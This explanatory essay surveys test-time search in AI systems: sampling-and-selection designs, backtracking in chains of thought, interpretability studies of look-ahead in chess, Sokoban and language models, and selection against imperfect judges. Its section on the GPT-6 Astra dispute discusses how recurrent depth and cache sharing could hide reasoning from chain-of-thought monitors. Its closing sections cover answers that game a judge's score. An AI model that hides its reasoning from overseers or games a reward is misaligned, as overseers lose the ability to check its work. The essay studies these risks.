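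The set-up OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is known mostly from reports. An editor's introduction to Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, describes the result as widely attributed to a large swarm of agents, and a VentureBeat headline put the number at 10,000. That number isn't enough to determine the design, since 10,000 agents could make rival attempts, split the proof into parts, or share discoveries.

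Naam doubts that agent numbers like these matter much for the hardest problems. In Naam's view, extra agents mainly add speed, and their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. Naam acknowledges that experimental data are scarce and that better ways of dividing problems could change this conclusion.

### Computation beyond the training range

Longer runs and larger teams help only if the system can use the extra computation. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two cases. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens per task in training. Longer reasoning may improve its results only up to that length, or it may keep improving them at a million tokens. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

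A single enormous training task could make the longest run misleading, so Tillman measures from a threshold N. Tasks that used more than N account for at most 1% of all training computation. Two numbers then describe a method. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope p compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If f(C) is the performance predicted by the trend at computation C, then

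actual performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N)).

For example, if the trend gives 60% at N and 80% at ten times N, and the model actually scores 70% there, p is 0.5.

Tillman thinks o1 and R1 probably lacked this ability and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum output to 65,536 tokens late in training, the model's accuracy and output length both jumped. The earlier limit may have held the model back, but this result doesn't show whether the model could have used the extra length without more training.

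Outsiders can rarely measure compute extrapolation, because developers don't publish how much computation each training task used. It could come from either kind of optimization. Tillman expects progress from managing a model's context better, which extends a single path, and from using more agents, which may compete or cooperate. Compute extrapolation would also make dangerous abilities harder to test for.

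Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that AI costs are rising partly because models now take on larger tasks. Higher spending therefore does not by itself show that a system is getting more out of extra computation. Suppose an AI spends $5 on a job that would cost $100 in human labour, and later spends $50 on one that would cost $1,000. Its spending has grown tenfold but is still 5% of the human cost. If it spent $50 on the original job to get a better result, the share would rise to 50%. Redwood reserves the term "inference scaling" for that kind of increase.

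Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from AI systems completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of what humans would cost, with gold at the mathematical olympiad a likely exception. This is an informed guess, since its graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea. By the same reasoning, the $20,000 compiler may be less an example of heavy computation than a large project done cheaply, because programmers would charge far more to write 100,000 lines of code.

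### The disclosed designs by date

"Not stated" in the table means that the source gives no detail.

| Date | System | What it generates | What selects | Feedback during the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | o1, ordinary use | One chain of thought | Nothing outside the chain, as far as disclosed | Results of code it runs | OpenAI; *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |
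| Sept 2024 | o1-ioi | 10,000 programs per part of a problem | Clustering, tests and a learned score | Contest results | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | One chain of thought | Nothing by default | None, as it uses no tools | Guo and colleagues |
| Feb 2025 | o3 on IOI problems | 1,024 programs per problem | Amount of computation used | Results of its own tests | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |
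| May 2025 | Claude 4, second set of scores | Several sequences | Internal scoring model | Not stated | Interconnects, quoting Anthropic |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | New versions of a program | Automatic evaluator | Scores of earlier versions | Google DeepMind's white paper |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | Not stated; observers infer several passes | Not stated; observers infer a consensus | Tool results | OpenAI; The Decoder; VentureBeat |
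| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | Solutions from several agents | The agents compare their outputs | Tool results and shared solutions | xAI; Epoch AI; Built In |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Many ideas at once | Not stated; ideas may be combined | Tool results | Google |
| Oct 2025 | GenCluster | Many programs | Clustering and ranking | A limited number of submissions | Samadi and colleagues |
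| Feb 2026 | Claude compiler team | Parts of one program | No choice among rivals described | Test results | Anthropic |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | One line of work, with notes | Auto-review can refuse an action | Tool results and user replies | OpenAI |

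## What written reasoning shows about search

As far as developers have disclosed, a reasoning model in ordinary use writes one chain of thought, and no outside software compares it with other chains. Any search must therefore happen in that chain's text or inside the network. The text is easier to study, because open models show it in full and researchers can train models on altered versions of it.

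### What would count as search

A chain of thought contains selection if the model writes out at least two options for the same decision, compares them by some standard, and builds the rest of the solution on one of them. The options may come one at a time, as long as the model drops the ones that fail. The chain of thought resembles tree search if the model also returns to an earlier point and continues from there. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines such a return formally. If a solution passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, an ordinary step goes from sᵢ to the next state, while a backtrack goes from sᵢ to an earlier state sⱼ (j < i).

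Under the labelling rules in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a step counts as verification only if it checks a computed result against a known condition, and as backtracking only if it abandons a failed approach for another. Using a phrase such as "wait" or "let me try something else", or restating an earlier result, is not enough for either label.

The following invented trace shows the differences. The task is to make 30 from 4, 6 and 9, using each number once.

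| Text of the trace | What the step does |
|---|---|
| "4 × 6 is 24 and 6 × 9 is 54. 24 is closer to 30, so start there." | Search: two options, a standard and a choice |
| "24 + 9 = 32. No, 33." | Correction: repairs a slip and keeps the plan |
| "33 is too high, and 24 − 9 = 15 is too low." | Verification: compares both results with the target |
| "Wait, let me try something else. 9 + 24 = 33. Not 30." | Repetition: the same sum in a different order |
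| "Back to the start. 4 × 9 = 36, which leaves 6." | Backtracking: returns to the original numbers and opens a new branch |
| "36 − 6 = 30." | Reaches the target |
| "So the answer is 4 × 9 − 6." | Restatement |

A program that counted the word "wait" would detect the repetition but miss the real backtrack. Correcting the sum is closer to control than to search, since the model continues along the same path.

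### Training on written searches

Researchers can also train a model on text that records a whole search, including the dead ends. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* with Countdown, a puzzle like the one above but with four numbers. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example of their format, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search begins with 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 must still be used, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. The search returns to the start, fails again with 2 × 3, and finally finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

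Gandhi and colleagues used 12 simple search programs to generate 500,000 search records, then trained a 250-million-parameter network on them from scratch. Only 57% of the records ended in a solution. They trained a second network only on correct solutions, one for every puzzle. On new sets of numbers, the network trained on searches solved 51.27% of the puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the second network.

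The network's outputs meet the criteria for search almost automatically, because the format names each state and each return. Unlike the search programs, the network also had to work out the result of every operation itself. After further training that rewarded correct answers, it solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve. This shows that a network trained on search records can carry out a search in text, but not that a reasoning model does so without such training.

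### Habits that make reinforcement learning work

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter language models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before this training, Qwen's text already contained more verification and backtracking. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that appears in successful attempts, so if a model almost never backtracks, there is little backtracking to strengthen.

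To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. When they used placeholder text of the same length instead, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so length did not explain the gain. Solutions that showed these habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct solutions. This is good causal evidence, though it comes from small models and one puzzle.

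Cai and colleagues wrote solutions with a fixed number of backtracks, meaning wrong turns followed by recoveries, and varied that number between training sets. They fine-tuned models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B. In Arc-1D, the model must find the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells.

| Puzzle | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
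|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Countdown | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |

More backtracking improved accuracy on harder puzzles but only lowered it on Arc-1D. Two other models showed broadly the same pattern, and one backtrack was also best for the newer Qwen3.5-2B on Countdown. The Sudoku results are less reliable. Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.9% with five backtracks but zero with one or ten, which looks more like failed training runs than an effect of the number of backtracks.

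Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.7% on Countdown with one backtrack and 32.4% with three. The average output lengths listed were similar, at 796 and 745 tokens, so length does not explain the difference.

Cai and colleagues also tried the method on MATH problems, where examples with one backtrack raised a very small model's accuracy from 20.8% to 25.7%. A stronger model had rewritten the solutions to add an error and a recovery, so some of the gain may come from how that model explains things.

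### Making a model keep thinking

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with chains of thought from a Gemini model. They then lengthened the new model's reasoning without training it further. When the model would have stopped reasoning, their software appended "Wait" instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it counted again and found three.

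This method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. When the software twice kept the model from stopping, adding "Wait" led to 16 correct answers, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word each led to 15. A difference of one problem is too small to show that the choice of word matters. Accuracy stopped improving after about six interruptions, and too many sent the model into repetitive loops.

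The result shows that generating more text can change an answer, but it is weak evidence of search. Recounting the letters corrects a mistake without considering another approach. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that when they kept only reasoning chains below a length limit, stricter limits gave higher accuracy. They suspect that the model was often on the right track from the start in short chains, while in long ones it had to recover from mistakes. Frequent backtracking may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling with the problem.

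### Wandering through the options

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argued that reasoning models don't explore systematically. They call an exploration systematic if every step is a legal move, it reaches a solution, and it contains no superfluous steps. A step is superfluous if the model could have left it out and still found the same solutions and ruled out the same dead ends.

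They also show why an unsystematic explorer can look competent. Suppose a puzzle takes d two-way decisions and has m solutions, and q is the chance that the model keeps the branch it needs at each decision. Then the chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ.

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, this is 99% for 20 decisions, 57% for 50 and 6% for 100. A benchmark of short puzzles would not reveal the problem. The formula simplifies by treating the routes to different solutions as independent, though real routes share branches.

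Lu and colleagues had models write their reasoning in a fixed format that a program could check. One task was to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B cycled through the same few ideas 90 times and ran out of tokens. In the main test, six models had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of which were identical. All six, including OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share of the orderings as their number grew.

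That task suits the argument because it requires finding every solution, whereas most problems need only one. The definition is also strict. It would exclude a careful search that ran out of time before reaching a solution, as well as simulated annealing, which can return to layouts it has already tried. Sonnet solved the 24 puzzle inefficiently, but it still raised several options, tested them against the target and kept the one that worked. The study is therefore evidence that these models searched, but badly. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

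### New abilities or better odds

Reinforcement learning clearly makes models more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models' coverage before and after such training, with up to 1,024 samples per problem.

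With one sample, the trained models did better than the original models, called base models, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models overtook them on all the benchmarks. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. In one training run, accuracy with a single sample rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) with 256 samples fell. The base models could also solve almost all the AIME problems that their trained versions could solve.

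Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's coverage, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions it answered correctly at least once. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one chain of thought was correct. They also found, on only two problems, that the base model assigned high probability to text from the trained model.

Training on a stronger model's chains of thought, by contrast, raised coverage at every number of samples. This fits the results of Cai and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning alone did not improve their models at Sudoku. The models improved only after fine-tuning on solutions from a search program.

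The main objection is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), cited in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave this possibility open. When they increased the number of attempts per training question from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, using the training methods of early 2025, so their evidence doesn't show what much longer training does to larger models.

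In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (May 2026), Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to the training data. Reinforcement learning can't be the whole cause, because coverage also shrinks under ordinary fine-tuning, as Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2021. Nguyen and colleagues argue that worked solutions contain forks, where several continuations look equally good and no reason is given for the one taken. A model that imitates such solutions learns to follow one continuation but not how to decide which.

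One experiment used a puzzle in which two chains of equations start from the same variable, but only one leads to the variable in the question. A solution that works forwards has to pick a chain at the first step, while one that works backwards from the question never faces a choice. Two small models fine-tuned on backward solutions kept nearly perfect coverage. With forward solutions, accuracy on a single sample improved throughout training, but coverage over many samples rose and then fell. The models also became very confident in their choice of chain, whether or not it was correct. Adding one sentence to each forward solution to explain the choice eliminated the drop in coverage.

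The same pattern appeared in a smaller test with reinforcement learning. Making the models begin their answers with different likely first words recovered much of the lost coverage, so more problems had a correct answer among the samples. The models could evidently still use the other approaches but rarely started on them. This weakens the claim that training destroys abilities, but leaves open whether enough reinforcement learning can create new ones.

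### How training can replace selection

If reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on answers that the base model could already reach, it does during training, on training questions, what best-of-n does while the user waits. A single answer from the trained model then resembles the one a verifier would have picked from many base-model answers, so the user needs neither the extra samples nor the verifier.

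Suppose a base model answers one question correctly 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training samples eight attempts at each, it will probably produce a correct answer to the first question, but has only a 15% chance of producing one to the second. Rewarding the approach that works on the first question may raise its success rate to 90%, but if the model then stops using the approach the second question needs, that question's rate may fall to zero. Average accuracy with one sample would then rise from 11% to 45%, while coverage, the share of questions answered correctly at least once, would drop from nearly 100% to 50% with 256 samples. A user selecting among the trained model's answers would therefore have less variety to choose from.

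Training is far from a complete replacement for search. Yue and colleagues found that a base model's coverage with 256 samples (the share of problems that at least one sample solves) exceeded the trained model's accuracy with one sample by more than 40 percentage points for all six training algorithms they tried. Using a perfect verifier to pick from the base model's samples would therefore still solve many more problems than taking one answer from the trained model.

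A chain of thought that goes straight to the answer can be the product of extensive selection that happened entirely during training. But training can also favour written search. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the primed Llama model backtracked and verified more after reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues saw outputs grow longer on Countdown and shorter on a task about finding the rule behind a list of numbers. Training seems to keep written search only where it helps earn the reward.

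### What the text can leave out

All this evidence comes from what models write, which may not fully report the computation that produced the answer. The *Stream of Search* records list every state and every return, but not the scores that decided which state to explore next, so the network had to learn that part of the search without writing it down. In the later Countdown experiment, Qwen at first wrote remarks about its results, such as that 280 was too high. Late in training, it wrote only one attempt after another until one worked. It was presumably still comparing each result with the target, but the comparison no longer appeared in the text.

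The text can also contain a comparison that didn't affect the answer. In the invented trace, the network might have selected 4 × 9 − 6 before it wrote the first line. Lu and colleagues describe final answers that contradict the reasoning before them. When they asked Sonnet 3.7 to summarize its attempts at the 24 game, its summary included only a few.

A trivial cue can affect whether a model writes out alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues asked a small DeepSeek model for the capital of Greece. When they made its reasoning begin with "The", it answered Athens. When they made it begin with "Okay", it compared Athens with Thessaloniki for several paragraphs and chose Thessaloniki. The second text describes a search with two candidates. The changed answer shows that the opening word mattered, but it doesn't show that comparing the cities led the model to choose Thessaloniki. To test that, researchers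 would have to edit the comparison and see whether the answer changes, or measure what the network computes as it writes.

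## What the inside of the network shows about search

A model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer, so researchers also study that computation directly. For each token, a language model passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers each layer outputs are called its activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read the activations, but they aren't labeled, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

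### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small program that learns to predict some quantity from a network's activations. To look for planning in a network that plays a board game, researchers can record its activations in thousands of positions, along with the moves played later. They train the probe on some positions and test it on others. If it predicts the later moves much better than a probe trained on the board position alone or on the activations of a network with random weights, the trained network has probably computed something about those moves.

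A probe can't show that the network uses this information, so researchers test that with an intervention, changing an activation and watching the output. They can set the activation to zero, add a pattern that represents a concept, or replace the activation's value with the one from a run on a slightly different input (activation patching). If changing one activation alters the output far more than changing others does, the network relies on that activation.

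Even then, the network may only be using information about a future step, without comparing options. Similarly, a driver may change lanes to prepare for a turn without ever having considered another route. To show that the network selects among options, a study would have to find at least two options inside it, something that rates them, and an output that depends on the ratings.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

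Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, normally combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search that runs outside it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network rates the legal moves in a single pass through 15 layers. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch the activations of one square at a time.

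The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, because easy positions may need no look-ahead. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, the third move counting Black's reply. They changed a detail of each board so that a different move became best, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations of one square from the changed board into the run on the original.

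In layer 10, patching the third move's destination square cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, averaged only 0.55.

One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe correctly identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

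This is strong evidence of look-ahead on hard puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. Leela's developers had trained this network on tree searches run by an earlier version, so it may have learned which moves those searches usually choose without learning to compare lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that the network compares lines of play. The study used 609 puzzles with two good lines, between which the network split its probability about evenly. Patching the square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line, so the network's rating of a first move seems to depend on where that move leads. Patching the square of one line's first move also raised the odds of the other, but this proves little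 on its own, because the probabilities of all moves add up to one and weakening any move strengthens the rest.

The attention head seemed to handle the two lines separately when both fitted the pattern it responds to. It looks as if each line gets its own score and the two interact only at the output, which would be a simple form of selection. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

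Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that learned preferences override look-ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a maze onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of how boxes move. The network runs its three main layers three times before each move.

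For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction, and another predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, so the plan improved although the board had not changed.

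To test whether the network follows these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added patterns to its activations that marked the short route as unused and pointed toward the long one. When they added these patterns in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of trials and the box took it in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

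The evidence that the network rates its plans is weaker. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route and then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues interpret this as evaluation, but they rely on individual examples, and a network could revise a single plan in this way without having a competing plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further by reading the weights of a similar network. They found sets of activations, called path channels, that each represent movement in one direction. The weights between them extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another route can form. If two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

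Interventions supported this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. After the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

Of all these cases, this one comes closest to selection. The network represents competing routes, the strength of their activations serves as a score, and the network never pushes a box along the losing route. However, the competition is between pieces of routes, and the study doesn't show the network ranking complete plans. The network is still a controller in the same sense as a chess program, because it computes again after every move and a bad push can't be undone.

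### Rhymes chosen a line ahead

Board games suit this research because a future move has a definite place on the board. In text, researchers first have to find activations that stand for a word the model has not yet written. Anthropic's interpretability team did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The team trained a second network to break down the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one concept.

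Given the first line of a rhyme, which mentioned a carrot and ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The planned word therefore influenced the words before it.

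The network represented two possible endings at once and could fall back on the second, so it did more than look ahead along a single continuation. It is less clear why the network ended the line with "rabbit". The carrot may simply have made "rabbit" the stronger association, much as the network gives some next tokens a higher probability than others without testing any of them. To show that the network evaluated the endings and chose between them, researchers would have to find activations that represent how well each ending suits the line, and show that changing those activations changes the choice.

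### A model with a readable answer at every loop

An ordinary language model sends each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends the activations through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. The loops add computation without adding weights or text. A chain of thought also lets a model build on its earlier results, but the model writes those results as words, which people can read.

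Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers first turn the question into activations h₀. A block of four layers, R, then runs 30 times, and a final part, C, can turn the result of any loop i into probabilities for the answer:

hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁)

pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ)).

The softmax function converts scores into probabilities that add up to one. Huginn's developers had varied the number of loops during training, so the final part learned to decode the activations after any loop. The probabilities pᵢ are therefore those the model would have output if it had stopped at loop i, and the researchers needed no separate probe.

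The researchers wrote 260 four-choice questions, including factual recall, arithmetic, logic and deliberately misleading items. Each question had one version with plausible wrong options, one with obviously unrelated ones, and one with no right option. They gave the model every version 25 times, shuffling the options each time to average out any preference for a position.

One question said that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are. The probabilities of the four options started out roughly equal, then "fish" took the lead, and then the model switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a revision when one option led for at least three loops in a row, and a different option later did the same and became the final answer. With plausible options, revisions occurred in 32% of cases.

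When the model revised its answer, it abandoned the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question in 72% of cases, the second most similar in 22% and the least similar in 6%. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%, but one in three is a fairer comparison because the three shares cover only wrong answers and add up to 100%. The shares therefore include no cases in which the model abandoned a right answer. Either that never happened or the breakdown omits those cases, and if they are omitted, the figures can't show how often revision did harm.

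The model reached the right answer in 52% of revisions. According to Cui and Ye, cases with a revision were 34% more accurate than the others. If that is a relative difference, the others were right about 39% of the time, so these questions were hard for the model. The researchers conclude that revising made the model more accurate, but the two groups contain different cases, and the researchers never tested what would happen if they prevented a revision.

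They also measured how long the model took to settle. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the probabilities changed from one loop to the next, and considered the model settled once this stayed at or below 0.01 for three loops in a row. The model stayed unsettled for 54% more loops with plausible options than with unrelated ones. (The abstract says that unrelated options shortened the unsettled phase by 54%, but the main text's figure implies about 35%.) When there was no right option, the probabilities remained spread out through all 30 loops.

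Cui and Ye describe this as search, but the changing probabilities could also mean that a single calculation was settling. A program that computes the square root of two by Newton's method, starting from 1, passes through 1.5 and 1.417 on its way to 1.414, but it never compares these numbers as alternatives. A looped network could likewise pass through "fish" because similarity in meaning affects its activations sooner than knowledge about starfish does. The calculation would then take longer to settle on harder questions, and might never settle on questions without a right answer, as happened in the experiment.

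The benchmark also supplied four candidate answers for every question, so the model didn't have to think of any, and the researchers tracked only how its probability was divided among them. They intervened on the input by changing the options, but they didn't change the activations between loops. Suppressing the leading option halfway through, for example, could show whether the model turns to the next best one. The study covers one small model, and Cui and Ye say that larger models and open-ended tasks are untested.

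### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth became a public issue just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when The Information reported that the new model used it. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, describes the technique as a way to save computation and says OpenAI applied it to only part of the model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Other critics worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the method and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning.

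OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the written reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the "depth of the computation graph" in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. If Pachocki meant the depth for each token, Astra can do at most about twice as much step-by-step work as GPT-4 before it has to write the next token.

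A post on the forum LessWrong, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent*, considers this partly reassuring because a model that runs 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once. Its guess of three or four loops for Astra is far below the 30 in Cui and Ye's experiment. Published models have also used fewer loops as they have grown. Huginn was trained with an average of 32, a later model called Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest so far, uses two. The remaining worry is that a developer can add loops much more easily than layers.

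With so few loops, there may be little revision to observe. A commenter on the post tested Ouro and found that for more than 95% of tokens, the output was the same after every loop. Many of the changes in the other tokens affected only phrasing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra's written reasoning as less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that an OpenAI researcher attributes the decline to greater intelligence, not architecture.

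Another LessWrong post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, objects that a per-token limit may not limit the hidden computation over a whole answer. A language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache and reads them as it processes later ones. In an ordinary model, results from late layers can reach early layers only through the tokens the model writes. A looped model can save memory by reusing places in the cache, which can open a second route. With ten loops and five places, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, so the first loop on the next token can read the result of the sixth loop on the previous token. Hidden reasoning could then grow with every token, even if the text was filler. OpenAI did not say how Astra's cache works in its statement about depth.

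In the post's tests, Astra did long chains of arithmetic with written reasoning switched off. It got half the answers right on chains about four times as long as those on which GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same accuracy, and seven times as long as those for GPT-4. Some of this advantage came from statistical shortcuts, but on new tasks designed to block them, Astra still did about three times as well as the other models tested.

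This is a striking result for a model said to be at most twice as deep as GPT-4, but it isn't evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way, because better training could also explain it. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that improved pretraining has made models much smarter even when they use no written reasoning. The test also can't show whether Astra searches internally. Each step of the arithmetic has one correct result, so a model can follow the whole chain without comparing options.

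## Experiments on how each design goes wrong

The software around a network can select among its outputs or feed results back to it, whether or not the network searches internally. If developers push either method too far, the score can keep rising while the results get worse. Experiments can measure this effect, which is known as Goodhart's law.

### Why the top score is usually too high

A judge's score for an answer reflects both the answer's quality and the judge's error, so choosing the highest score favours answers the judge overrates as well as good ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

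Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge adds an independent error of the same size. On average, best-of-n then gives:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the winning score is error, however many candidates there are. In general, the share that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance of the scores. With a noisier judge, whose errors have four times the variance of quality, only a fifth of the winning score reflects quality, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a quality of 1.45.

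True quality still rises with every added candidate in this example, so ordinary noise wastes effort but doesn't make selection harmful. Quality falls only if the judge makes another kind of error. For example, a judge trained on examples in which longer answers were better may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a trick that earns the top score but makes the answer worthless. Best-of-10 returns such an answer about 10% of the time, best-of-100 about 63%, and best-of-500 about 99%.

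### How far selection moves from the model

To compare experiments, researchers usually measure how strongly a system selects by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of answers that selection returns and the distribution the model produces on its own. They divide each returned answer's probability under selection by its probability under the model alone, take the logarithm, and average over the returned answers.

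For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of n samples has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the best-of-n samples gives the formula. Its value is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3.

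Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this value is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely answers and the judge prefers one. Selection can at most double that answer's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples grows. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice among the samples, as with long texts, but it can be far too high for multiple-choice questions.

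### Quality that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurement of over-selection. Human ratings of so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then used the smaller models to select answers and the large model to grade the selected answers.

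The grade at first rose with the number of candidates and later fell, while the small judge's own score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the change in true quality:

R(d) = d(α − βd).

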